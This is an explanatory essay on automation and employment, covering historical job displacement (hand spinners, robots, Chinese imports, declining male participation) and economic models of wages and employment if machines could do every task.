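The Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles, which its staff use to classify the answers people write on census forms. The bureau adds a title when enough people write one that fits no existing entry. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. Restaurants had employed people to choose wine long before 2010, but too few for the bureau to list them separately. Many other new titles also describe specialities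 that had become common, or old trades that use new equipment, such as an electrician who installs solar panels.

Nobody knows how many people hold each title, because the bureau counts workers only in a few hundred broader occupations. If 40% of the titles within an occupation are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 40% of its workers have new titles. A check against full records from 1940 suggests that occupations with a larger share of new titles do have a larger share of workers in those titles, but the difference is smaller than this rule implies, so the 60% may be too high. Obsolete titles cause an error in the other direction, because the bureau seldom deletes them and they make the old part of the list look larger than it is.

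Though approximate, the estimate shows how much employment has depended on new work. About 60% of American adults had a job in 2018. If 60% of those jobs had new titles, only 24% of adults were working under a title that already existed in 1940, not far above the threshold of one in five. Without new kinds of work, many of the people in newer jobs would presumably have done older ones, probably for lower pay, so employment would not have fallen to 24%.

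From 1940 to 1980, much new work was in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since then, it has been mostly in the professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. New job titles account for an estimated 74% of professional employment, compared with 46% of production employment.

Autor and colleagues studied where new work comes from by comparing the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They classified a patent as *augmentation* if it resembled what an occupation produces, because it might improve or extend the product. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the work of beauticians. They classified a patent as *automation* if it resembled the tasks workers perform. A 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine matched the work of mail handlers. Many occupations had many patents of both kinds.

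New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents, and employment there grew. Automation patents reduced employment and did not bring new titles. To test whether the patents caused these changes, Autor and colleagues used only the variation in patenting that followed from technical breakthroughs two decades earlier, and found the same pattern. Their results also suggest that automation has reduced employment more strongly since 1980, while the effect of augmentation has not grown, though they warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

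The finding that automation brings no new work is compatible with what happened at the telephone exchanges. Autor and colleagues looked for new job titles within automated occupations, while the new secretarial jobs appeared outside the occupation that AT&T had automated. Still, their findings make it seem less likely that displacement automatically leads to new work. New work depends on inventions that extend what people can produce and on customers who want the result, and neither has to arrive at the same pace as automation.

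### The lump of labour

The amount of work in an economy is not fixed, so an hour of work taken over by a machine does not necessarily leave one hour less for people. Assuming that it does is called the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, a term that goes back to the British economist David Schloss in 1891, and people who expect machines to leave everyone idle are often accused of it. Between 1910 and 1970, the American farm workforce shrank by more than 8 million, while total employment rose from around 35 million to 79 million. Later in the century, tens of millions of women took paid jobs without putting a similar number of men out of work.

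The argument supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. If work is measured by the hours that people would need to do it all, then

hours people work = total work × share of it that people do

Suppose people do all the work in an economy, which takes 100 hours. Machines then take over half of the tasks, but cheaper goods and new products double the total to 200 hours, so people still work 100. If the total doubles again to 400 hours and machines do nine-tenths of it, people work only 40 hours, less than half as much as at the start, even though the total amount of work has quadrupled.

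The lump of labour fallacy is to assume that the total amount of work is fixed. Someone who says that growth will always provide enough work for people makes a similar mistake about people's share of the total, by assuming that it can't fall faster than the total rises. Rejecting the fallacy therefore shows only that there may be more work to do, and leaves open whether people or machines will do it.

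Unlike farmhands, horses could not move to new kinds of work when machines replaced them. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and only 3 million in 1960. The country had far more to haul in 1960, but tractors and lorries could do the extra hauling too. A farmhand who lost his job to a tractor could drive a lorry, keep accounts or nurse the sick, which no machine of the time could do. People kept getting the new work because they were better at it or cheaper than machines, and a machine that could also learn each new task as it appeared would remove that advantage.

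### The automation scare of the 1960s

Americans had a version of this debate 60 years ago, when computers began to run assembly lines and do office work. In *Confronting Automation*, McGee describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public, with predictions that the new machines would put millions out of work. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed retraining several hundred thousand workers whose skills had become obsolete. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, told President Johnson that machines would soon produce almost without limit with little human labour. The group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

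Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Only two of its 14 members were economists, according to The New York Review of Books, one of them Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on growth. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that technology destroys particular jobs without reducing the total amount of work. It blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years on weak demand.

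The commission's reasoning was partly arithmetic. If output per worker grows by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, customers have to buy about 4.5% more each year to keep unemployment from rising. When spending grows more slowly, workers lose their jobs even if technology is advancing at its usual pace, and governments can respond with tax cuts or more spending. The commission still thought that some people would need help, so it proposed public jobs for those who could not find work and a minimum income for families.

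Events soon supported the commission. Unemployment fell from around 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, when the report came out, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). Clerical work, which many people had expected computers to eliminate, kept growing for years. The share of adults with a job was about 56% in 1964 and is about 59% today.

This was only a partial test of whether automation can cause mass unemployment. A large tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War raised demand, so unemployment could have fallen even if automation had been destroying jobs unusually fast. Computers at the time could also do very few of the tasks that displaced workers moved into. The forecasters of 1964 were wrong about the following decades partly because they overestimated what computers could do.

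Low unemployment also hid a long decline in the share of men in the labour force. By 1969 that share had fallen to about 80%, while only 3.5% of the labour force was unemployed. Some of the men who had left were retired or studying, but others of working age had stopped looking for a job.

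## Where displaced workers stayed out of work

A national employment rate can hold steady even when people who lost their work to machines never find more, because newcomers taking other jobs offset the loss. One of the largest known cases is hand spinning in Britain, which disappeared within about two generations, long before anyone counted the unemployed.

### The hand spinners

Before the 1770s, women and children spun most of Britain's yarn at home, usually for merchants who paid them by the piece. A hand-loom weaver could use the yarn of as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Burnette. Spinning fitted around other tasks, so many women did it in the months when farms had no work for them.

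Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, worked as spinners around 1770. Machines driven by water and later by steam raised output per spinner more than 100-fold by 1830. Cheap yarn sold well, but Britain would have had to sell 100 times as much to keep the same number of spinners employed. By 1851 the new factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. About 7.5% of the population therefore had to find other work or go without it. Bessen's account of American cotton mills that kept hiring as their machines improved is consistent with this, because a count of mill workers leaves out the women who used to spin at home.

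Officials did not record unemployment at the time, so Schneider collected more than 200 written sources describing the work women could get in particular places. In the 1760s and 1770s the travel writer Arthur Young found work for women almost everywhere he went. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief published replies from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, and another 14% reported none. Among the places that appear in both sources, more than 40% had spinning in Young's day and none did in the 1830s, when half reported little or irregular work.

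The job losses in spinning began in the 1780s and their effects lasted until at least the mid-1830s, according to Schneider (2023), *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*. That is longer than most working lives, so many of the women without work by the mid-1830s were the daughters and granddaughters of spinners. A girl who lost her spinning work at 15 in 1785, for example, would have been 64 in 1834.

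The number of jobs lost is uncertain. Schneider cites an estimate by the historian Craig Muldrew that spinning employed perhaps a tenth of England's population, or roughly 650,000 people. *Alice Clark 100 Reading Group* (2019), a post on the history blog The Many-Headed Monster, gives Muldrew's figure as 1.5 million women, nearly three-quarters of all those over 14. The figures may differ partly because one counts every woman who spun a little, while the other converts their work into full-time jobs.

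The economic historian Robert Allen disputes evidence about the spinners' wages in *Spinning their wheels*, objecting that nobody knows how many hours they worked. Not knowing their hours also makes it hard to judge how much work they lost. The Economic History Society's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* describes how some also spun for parishes and charities, so part of the employment in 1770 was closer to poor relief than to an ordinary job.

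Only about one parish in ten replied to the commission, and its focus on poverty may have biased the answers. Britain's population had nearly doubled since 1770, and farming had slumped after the Napoleonic Wars, so women might have been short of work in 1834 even without spinning machines. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

It seems safe to say that hundreds of thousands of women and children lost their income from spinning and that many did not replace it. If all of them had been adults and none had ever found other work, about 12 of every 100 adults would have lost work. Some historians have argued that other rural trades absorbed the spinners, or that women gave up paid work because they preferred to be at home. J. H. Clapham made the first argument in 1926 without offering evidence, as Schneider and Vipond (2023) point out in *The Past and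 Future of Work*. The second is hard to reconcile with parishes that reported no work for women at all.

Whether this counts as technological unemployment depends partly on the definition. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) found that some economists use the term when one occupation loses its work, and others only when the national unemployment rate rises. Few say how long the effect must last. Economists who agree on what happened to the spinners can therefore still disagree about whether machines cause unemployment.

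English bootmaking mechanized later and with far less harm to workers. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) quotes a study by Vipond that used census records from 1851 to 1911. About 152,000 handicraft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Few bootmakers had to leave the trade, which shrank because young men stopped joining it, much as farmers' children stopped farming. The spinners' work disappeared too quickly for their trade to shrink this way, and the factories needed few of them.

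### Industrial robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) uses modern records to compare places that adopted many industrial robots with places that adopted few. It defines industrial robots as reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers.

Nobody counted robots town by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how exposed each area was from the industries it had in the first place. In simplified form,

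exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a town with a tenth of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and a town without car plants has an exposure of zero. American firms might have bought robots because of troubles that would have reduced employment anyway, so Acemoglu and Restrepo relied on how fast the same industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using them.

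One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including some in shops, construction and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. The most exposed areas had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the result doesn't depend on the car industry. Investment in computers and other machinery had no such effect.

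The national effect is smaller, about 0.2 points or 3.3 jobs per robot, because people everywhere gain from cheaper cars and from the profits. Comparing areas can't reveal a benefit they all share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated this figure from a model of how areas trade with one another, and it is less certain than the local estimate.

Germany has several times as many robots per worker as the United States, but total employment there did not fall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared German areas between 1994 and 2014. Each robot eliminated about two factory jobs, but new service jobs in the same areas made up for them. Most of the factory workers stayed with their employers, often in a different role. Young people, however, became less likely to go into manufacturing.

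Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries across 17 countries and also found that robots did not significantly reduce total employment, though they did reduce less skilled workers' share of it. German unions and works councils often accept smaller pay rises in return for job security, which may explain some of the difference from the United States. Germany also makes many of the robots and exports much of what they produce.

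Even the American estimate is small compared with the fall that would make paid work rare. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, a fall from 60% to 20% would require another 200 robots per thousand workers. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, and a machine that could also do service jobs would have different effects.

### Towns that lost factories to Chinese imports

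Imports can eliminate factory jobs much as machines do. Imports from China surged in the 2000s and levelled off around 2010. They hit some American areas hard and barely affected others, which makes them a good test of how fast a place recovers from losing jobs.

Few people who lost factory jobs to competition from China moved to other industries or other towns, although standard economic theory predicts that they would. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found this in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, which followed the affected areas to 2019. The competition lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total fall in that share. The overall employment rate fell by about 1.3 points, 86% as much, whereas it would not have changed if everyone affected had found other work nearby.

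Those are averages, and some areas did much worse. Between 2000 and 2019, the employment rate at ages 18 to 64 fell 7 percentage points more in the hardest-hit area than in the average one, from all causes. Autor and colleagues calculate that average real income fell in a substantial share of areas, even after allowing for cheaper goods. They found a similar pattern, though of a different size, in places that have lost coal jobs since the 1980s.

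Moving to another state has become less common in the US. In 1980, 9.9% of Americans had done so in the previous five years, compared with 8.9% in 2000, according to *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney, 2020). People have also become less likely to leave an area when its economy turns down. One reason may be that moving pays less than it used to. Big cities once offered people without a degree better-paid jobs than they could get elsewhere, but many of those jobs have gone, and housing in prosperous cities is expensive.

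*Places versus People*, a 2025 study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two other economists, used records that follow individual workers. The number of jobs in the affected areas had more than recovered by 2019, though the employment rate had not. Most of the growth was in fairly low-paid services such as health care, schools, shops and restaurants. These jobs went mainly to immigrants and to young adults who had been children when the factories closed, and few went to former factory workers. Similarly, after telephone exchanges were automated, the young women who found other work were mostly not the operators who had lost their jobs.

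### Men in their prime working years

The longest decline among people of working age is that of American men aged 25 to 54. In the mid-1950s, more than 97% of them had a job or were looking for one. The Economic Policy Institute gives these figures for the years since:

| Men aged 25–54 in the labour force | 1979 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.4% | 88.2% | 89.3% |
| With a four-year degree | 97.0% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
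| Without one | 93.6% | 85.4% | 86.3% |

The participation rate of men without a degree fell by 8.2 percentage points in 35 years, almost three times the fall among graduates. Manufacturing's share of men's jobs fell from 28.5% in 1979 to 12.8% in 2024. The armed forces also shrank, from one member for every seven civilian men of prime age in 1967 to one for every thirty in 2023. Official participation rates leave out people in uniform, so men with poor civilian prospects who would once have been soldiers are now counted as out of work.

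Abraham and Kearney reviewed the possible causes, but for a shorter period and for everyone aged 16 and over. Between 1999 and 2018, the share of this population with a job fell from 64.3% to 60.4%. Ageing alone would have lowered it by 3.8 points, nearly all of the fall. Lower employment among people under 55 lowered it by another 2.7 points. The share fell no further mainly because more people over 55 were working.

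For five causes, Abraham and Kearney found good enough evidence to estimate the effect on the employment rate:

| Cause | Reduction, 1999–2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Imports from China | 0.92 |
| Industrial robots | 0.43 |
| More people on disability benefits | 0.17 |
| More people with prison records | 0.12 |
| Higher minimum wages | 0.10 |

Together these come to 1.74 points, or nearly two-thirds of the 2.7. The sum is only a rough guide because the causes interact. A man who loses a factory job to imports may look for another if he has no other income, or apply for disability benefits if he can get them. The figures for imports and robots also draw on local comparisons like those described above, so they aren't independent evidence for those findings.

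The estimate for prison records shows how much guesswork such a ranking can involve. It is based on a study of Harris County, Texas, where defendants were randomly assigned to courtrooms, some much more likely than others to send people to prison. Among defendants who had been earning a reasonable living, two years or more in prison lowered the chance of having a job two years after release by 39 percentage points. To estimate a national total of about 307,000 missing workers, Abraham and Kearney had to assume how many former prisoners had earned that much before prison and how many went to prison only because sentencing had become harsher.

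Prison also raises the official employment rate, because the survey leaves out prisoners. In 2014 about 66% of Black men aged 20 to 39 had jobs by the official count, but 62% if prisoners are included. For white men of the same age, including prisoners lowers the rate by about one percentage point.

Abraham and Kearney could not estimate how much opioids, better home entertainment or changing attitudes to men without jobs affected employment, because it is hard to tell cause from effect. A time diary doesn't show whether a man quit work to play video games or plays them because nobody will hire him. Painkillers raise a similar problem, because people in pain may both take more of them and find it harder to work.

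Most accounts list weaker demand for less educated workers first among the causes, and pay fell along with employment, which is consistent with that explanation. In *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men* (2019), Binder and Bound report that hourly pay for the typical prime-age man with only a high-school diploma fell by about 18% after inflation between 1973 and 2015. But they doubt that lower pay alone drove so many men out of work. Men's decisions to work don't usually respond that strongly to wages, and participation kept falling in years when pay was rising. They suspect that family life made the decline worse, because men with poor earnings are less likely to marry, and a man without a family to support has less reason to take a bad job. On this view, it is a mistake to try to assign each cause its own share of the decline.

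The Economic Policy Institute blames long periods of high unemployment for much of the decline. It compares 1995–2000 and 2014–2024, when unemployment averaged 4.7%, with the rest of the period since 1979, when it averaged 6.8%. Prime-age men's participation rose by about 0.1 percentage points a year in the low-unemployment years and fell by about 0.2 points a year in the others. For prime-age men and women together, participation fell from 84.1% in 1999 to 80.8% in 2015. Many economists at the time treated that fall as permanent, but by 2024 participation had risen to 83.6%.

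Women account for about four-fifths of that rebound. Their participation rose by more than 4 points between 2015 and 2024, to a record 77.9%, while men's rose by 1 point. Black men did better than men as a whole and returned to their 2000 rate. But men without a degree have regained only 0.9 of the 8.2 points they lost, despite a decade of mostly low unemployment. A strong economy evidently stops the decline and can draw some men back, but at the past decade's pace, men without a degree would need most of a century to regain the rest.

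### The lowest employment rates in large groups and regions

Even among American men with the least schooling, most have jobs. The figures below for Americans come from Abraham and Kearney, and the figures for places are rounded from official surveys.

| Group or place | Ages | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|
| US men without a high-school diploma, 2018 | 45–54 | 72% |
| Black US men, including prisoners, 2014 | 20–39 | 62% |
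| US women without a high-school diploma, 2018 | 25–34 | 43% |
| Sicily, Calabria and Campania, 2019 | 15–64 | about 41% |
| South Africa, recent years | 15–64 | about 40% |
| McDowell County, West Virginia, recent years | 16 and over | under one-third |
| Gaza Strip, 2022 | 15 and over | about 22% |

Most of these groups would have to lose at least half of their remaining jobs to reach an employment rate of one in five. The comparison slightly overstates employment in the places in southern Italy, where including pensioners would lower the rate to about a third, but surveys there also miss some people who work off the books. Many of the American women in the table are looking after small children, so displacement is not the main reason for their low rate.

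Roughly four in ten working-age adults in South Africa have had jobs for most of the time since apartheid ended in 1994. Apartheid had confined much of the Black population to areas with few jobs and given it poor schooling, and many people still live far from employers. Unemployment has been above 20% for decades, so a job shortage this large can evidently last a generation.

Gaza came close to the threshold even before the war that began in October 2023. About two-fifths of its adults were in the labour force, and nearly half of those had no job. Few women were in the labour force. Since 2007, Israel and Egypt had tightly restricted the movement of goods and people across Gaza's borders. Foreign aid supported most households.

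McDowell County is the only place in the table where mechanization caused much of the job loss. Coal companies mechanized their mines there after the Second World War and needed far fewer men, and demand for the coal later fell too. The county's population fell from almost 100,000 in 1950 to about 19,000 in 2020. Most people who could find work elsewhere left, and many of those who remain are old or disabled and live on federal benefits that taxpayers in the rest of the country fund.

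## What happens to employment if machines can do every task

Until now, machines have left some tasks that only people could do, and displaced workers who found new jobs moved to those tasks. With full automation, machines could do everything that employers pay people to do. That would not by itself put everyone out of work, because a machine that can do a job may cost more than a person or earn its owner more doing something else. No economy has reached this point, so the evidence consists of a much-quoted analogy and a handful of economic models, which can show only what follows from their assumptions.

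### The horse comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses lost theirs in farming when tractors replaced them.

The comparison is uncomfortable because horses did so well at first. The United States had 4.3 million of them in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to Albrecht's *You are not a horse*. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who write about technology and work, as saying that horse numbers grew even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. The number of horses on farms then collapsed, as already described. The whole horse population fell by 85% between 1910 and 1960, according to the blog post *Learning (more) from horse employment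 history*.

Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that horses looked more productive as they disappeared. If a harvest stays at 1,000 tons while the number of horses drops from 100 to 20, output per horse rises from 10 tons to 50, though no horse works any harder. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that an economy still needs its workers.

Horses were replaced once an extra horse was no longer worth its feed and care, according to Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015). Their use had grown for eighty years while machines improved, with no sign of the coming decline. The same could be true of people, but the analogy can't establish that it is. Albrecht objects that going from "tractors replaced horses" to "AI will replace people" relies on several unstated assumptions, including how good a substitute AI is, and that horses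 had basically one job. Leontief's prediction has also not come true so far. American unemployment topped 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since, and the typical worker's real wage has not fallen.

People also have powers that horses lacked. They can own the machines, vote, and turn down a job that pays too little. In an article excerpted in Afflictor's *It's Not Unreasonable To Expect People To Vote For Policies*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect people to vote for policies that spare them the fate of the horse. But these powers protect a person's standard of living better than a job. Someone who owns shares in the machines, or whose government taxes the machines, can live well without an employer. Someone who can afford to refuse bad work may well do so. A person with no property and no vote might have little more choice than a horse whose work was no longer worth its feed.

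### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what would happen to wages on the way to full automation. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can do. They break work down into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers needs very little computing, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal. As computing power grows, machines can do more complex tasks.

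New occupations do not protect workers from automation in this model, because they only combine the same small tasks in new ways. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did before.

Producing anything takes a mixture of all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another. A machine does any task within its reach exactly as well as a person. Suppose there are *K* machines for each worker and machines can do a share *a* of all tasks. With a moderate difficulty of substitution (an elasticity of 0.5), the model's formulas come down to

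output per worker = 1 / (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²)

wage = (output per worker)² × (1 − *a*)²

where 1 is what a worker produces without machines. With ten machines per worker, this gives:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
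| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises the wage at first. When machines can do 70% of tasks, people can concentrate on the other 30%, where they are still scarce, while machines produce plenty of everything else. Past that point, too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks. When machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks, or about 91%, people are no scarcer than machines. If machines can do still more, some people go back to doing the same work as machines, for what it would cost to use a machine instead. When tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the wage drop comes later and faster. In an example from Korinek and Suh, also with ten machines per worker, wages climb until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

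Investment has the opposite effect. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2, because the extra machines make the remaining human tasks very valuable. At 100% automation, the wage is 1 however many machines there are, because no human tasks remain. The long-run wage therefore depends on whether machines can eventually do every task.

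They will if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, which is plausible because the brain's computing power is finite. Wages then collapse, however much people save and invest, and they start falling before the last task goes. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain, and wages may rise forever provided that the supply of machines grows fast enough. In the version that Korinek and Suh simulate, the economy can build up machinery by 18% a year in the long run. The results depend on how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks:

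- If it shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation means faster wage growth.
- Between 9% and 18% a year, wages still grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%.
- Above 18% a year, automation outruns investment, and wages fall to what a machine earns.

Four simulations show how different the path could be:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
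|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

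The fourth scenario is a reason not to read too much into a wage collapse while it is happening, because wages would follow much the same path for several years whether or not they later recovered.

In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, machines also do research, so technology improves faster and faster, and wages can rise strongly even after labor is no longer scarce. In another, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, so investment eventually stalls and wages fall to what a machine earns, even in the business-as-usual scenario. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

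A government could also hold back automation to keep wages growing. In the simulation, this reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all of the output it could have had.

### The most an employer would pay

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can already do every kind of work, given enough computing power (*compute*), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Pascual Restrepo, who measured the effects of robots on American towns with Daron Acemoglu, then asks which work people would still do and what it would pay.

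Restrepo's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of work. *Bottleneck work* must keep increasing, or else economic growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. Producing energy, growing food, delivering goods and doing science are likely examples. *Supplementary work* can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests the arts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

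Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. The number of people is fixed, so if they made all the deliveries, for example, the economy would soon produce far more than they could deliver. Extra deliveries would become so valuable that someone would pay for the compute to provide them. Supplementary work doesn't have to be automated in this way, and people may go on doing some of it without competition from computers.

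In either case, nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to replace her with compute:

wage ceiling = compute needed to do an hour of her work × price of a unit of compute

If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 15 units of compute and each unit costs $2, no employer will pay her more than $30 an hour. She earns the most by specializing in whichever of her tasks is hardest for computers. People in bottleneck work that computers also do earn exactly what it would cost to replace them with compute. People in supplementary work that computers don't do earn less than their replacement cost, because employers would switch to compute if these workers cost more.

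Wages stay above zero because compute always has another use. An hour of the nurse's work frees 15 units of compute, which can produce $30 worth of something else. But the economy keeps growing after this value levels off. If all the workers in a country can earn at most $10 trillion a year in total, they receive half of national income when it is $20 trillion, a tenth when it is $100 trillion and a hundredth when it is $1,000 trillion. As national income grows without limit, labour's share approaches zero, even though nobody's pay has been cut.

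That limit may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains could therefore perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷, and computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. The comparison is rough, because a program may need much more or much less computing than a brain for the same task. In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing capacity can keep growing at its past pace, because chips are improving more slowly than they used to.

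The most important consequence for the future of paid work may be that, in the economy Restrepo describes, output would hardly change if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today's economy would collapse. One difficulty with paying most adults not to work has been that they produce the income that would pay for it, and full automation would remove that difficulty.

### Whether comparative advantage would protect jobs

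Many economists expect people to keep their jobs even if machines are better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. This idea, from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, is that everyone should do the work for which they give up the least other work. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who is faster than his apprentice at every task. He still leaves bobbin winding to the apprentice, because each hour he spent on it would be an hour away from the loom.

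If a machine can do $1,000 worth of medical research or give 10 haircuts in an hour, each haircut it gives costs $100 in lost research. A barber who gives two haircuts an hour can keep his customers at any price below $100, and could in principle earn up to $200 an hour. This holds even if the machine is cheap to build and run because, as the blog Noahpinion argues, that doesn't reduce the value of what the machine could be doing instead.

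But that value depends on how many machines there are. Their owners put the first ones to the most valuable uses and later ones to less valuable uses. Once there are so many that another hour of machine research is worth only $50, a haircut by machine costs $5 and the barber can earn at most $10 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage exists at which he is worth employing, but Lewis points out in *AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage* that this wage may be too low to live on. Similarly, a horse in 1950 could still have pulled a cart more cheaply than some tractors if it had not needed food.

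Restrepo also objects to the idea, common among people who invoke Ricardo, that machines would do some kinds of work and people the rest. That division would suit partners of similar size, but the machines' capacity keeps growing. If computers did only research and people did only farming, research would expand without limit while the supply of food stood still. Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods implies only that at least one country specializes. If one country is large enough, as computers would be here, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which the small one can sell.

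The two sides agree on more than it seems, because Restrepo's wage ceiling is itself a measure of opportunity cost. In his model the ceiling never reaches zero, since even the last unit of compute adds something to output. Thompson and colleagues question the underlying assumption that doubling labour and compute always doubles output. If materials run short, each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, and the ceiling falls as compute becomes plentiful.

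### Why the models differ on wages

Korinek and Suh predict that full automation makes wages collapse, while Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn more than before. They disagree mostly because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares his automated economy with one that has no compute. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their total pay cannot fall below its old level. In the table above, too, the wage under full automation is no lower than the wage without machines. It is low only compared with the peak of 4.7, which wages reached because machines could do most tasks but not all.

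Machines already do much of the work in rich countries, so these countries are somewhere on the way up or down that hill. For people working now, the relevant comparison is between partial and full automation, and Thompson and colleagues are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would gain from the change. Restrepo's argument also fails if people and machines both need something scarce besides compute, such as land, because people in the zone without AI would have to outbid the machines' owners for it.

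The models also differ on whether tasks ever run out. Restrepo assumes a fixed list of tasks, all of which computers can eventually do. This matches Korinek and Suh's case in which task complexity has a limit, and it rules out their more optimistic result, in which wages rise forever because harder tasks always remain. Korinek and Suh also assume that a machine equals a person at any task within its reach, so everyone ends up with the same low wage. Restrepo instead lets the amount of compute needed to replace a person vary, so some people keep high pay because replacing them takes a lot of compute.

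Neither model predicts how many people would work. Both assume that people supply a fixed amount of labour at any wage, so everyone has work even when wages collapse. When Korinek and Suh allow for workers with different skills, they write that the share who are gainfully employed declines. They mean that a smaller share of people still earn more than a machine, and in the model the others keep working.

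### From a wage to an employment rate

The argument is incomplete without the reservation wage, because a person will be out of work whenever her wage ceiling is below it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each worker's reservation wage is her other weekly income divided by 80.

Take 100 adults, 60 of whom have jobs. Compute costs $2 a unit, and everyone who works earns their full ceiling and stays in the same line of work:

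| Adults | Compute to replace an hour of work | Wage ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nurses and carers | 15 units | $30 |
| 13 builders and repairers | 9 units | $18 |
| 15 drivers and warehouse staff | 6 units | $12 |
| 20 office workers | 3 units | $6 |
| 40 pensioners, students and others | | Would not work at any of these wages |

Each adult also receives the same weekly income from the machines, whether as an owner or from the government. The last column shows what happens if better programs halve the compute needed for these jobs while its price stays at $2:

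| Weekly income without work | Reservation wage | Employment rate | With ceilings halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 60% | 60% |
| $400 | $5.00 | 60% | 40% |
| $640 | $8.00 | 40% | 25% |
| $1,000 | $12.50 | 25% | 12% |
| $1,600 | $20.00 | 12% | 0% |

The employment rate could be 60% or 12% with the same technology. In the top row, everyone who worked before still works, however low the pay, because they have nothing else to live on. With the ceilings halved, an office worker earns $3 an hour and works almost 57 hours a week, if her necessities cost $100 a week as in the earlier example. Nearly all income would go to the owners of compute, so if few people owned any, the economy could be fully automated and still have many badly paid workers.

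Headcounts can also include people who work very little. An office worker who received $400 a week and could earn $6 an hour would choose to work less than seven hours a week, yet official statistics would count her as employed. If employers offered only 40-hour jobs, she would not work, because her reservation wage for such a job would double to $10. Employment rates would then fall from those in the third column to those in the fourth.

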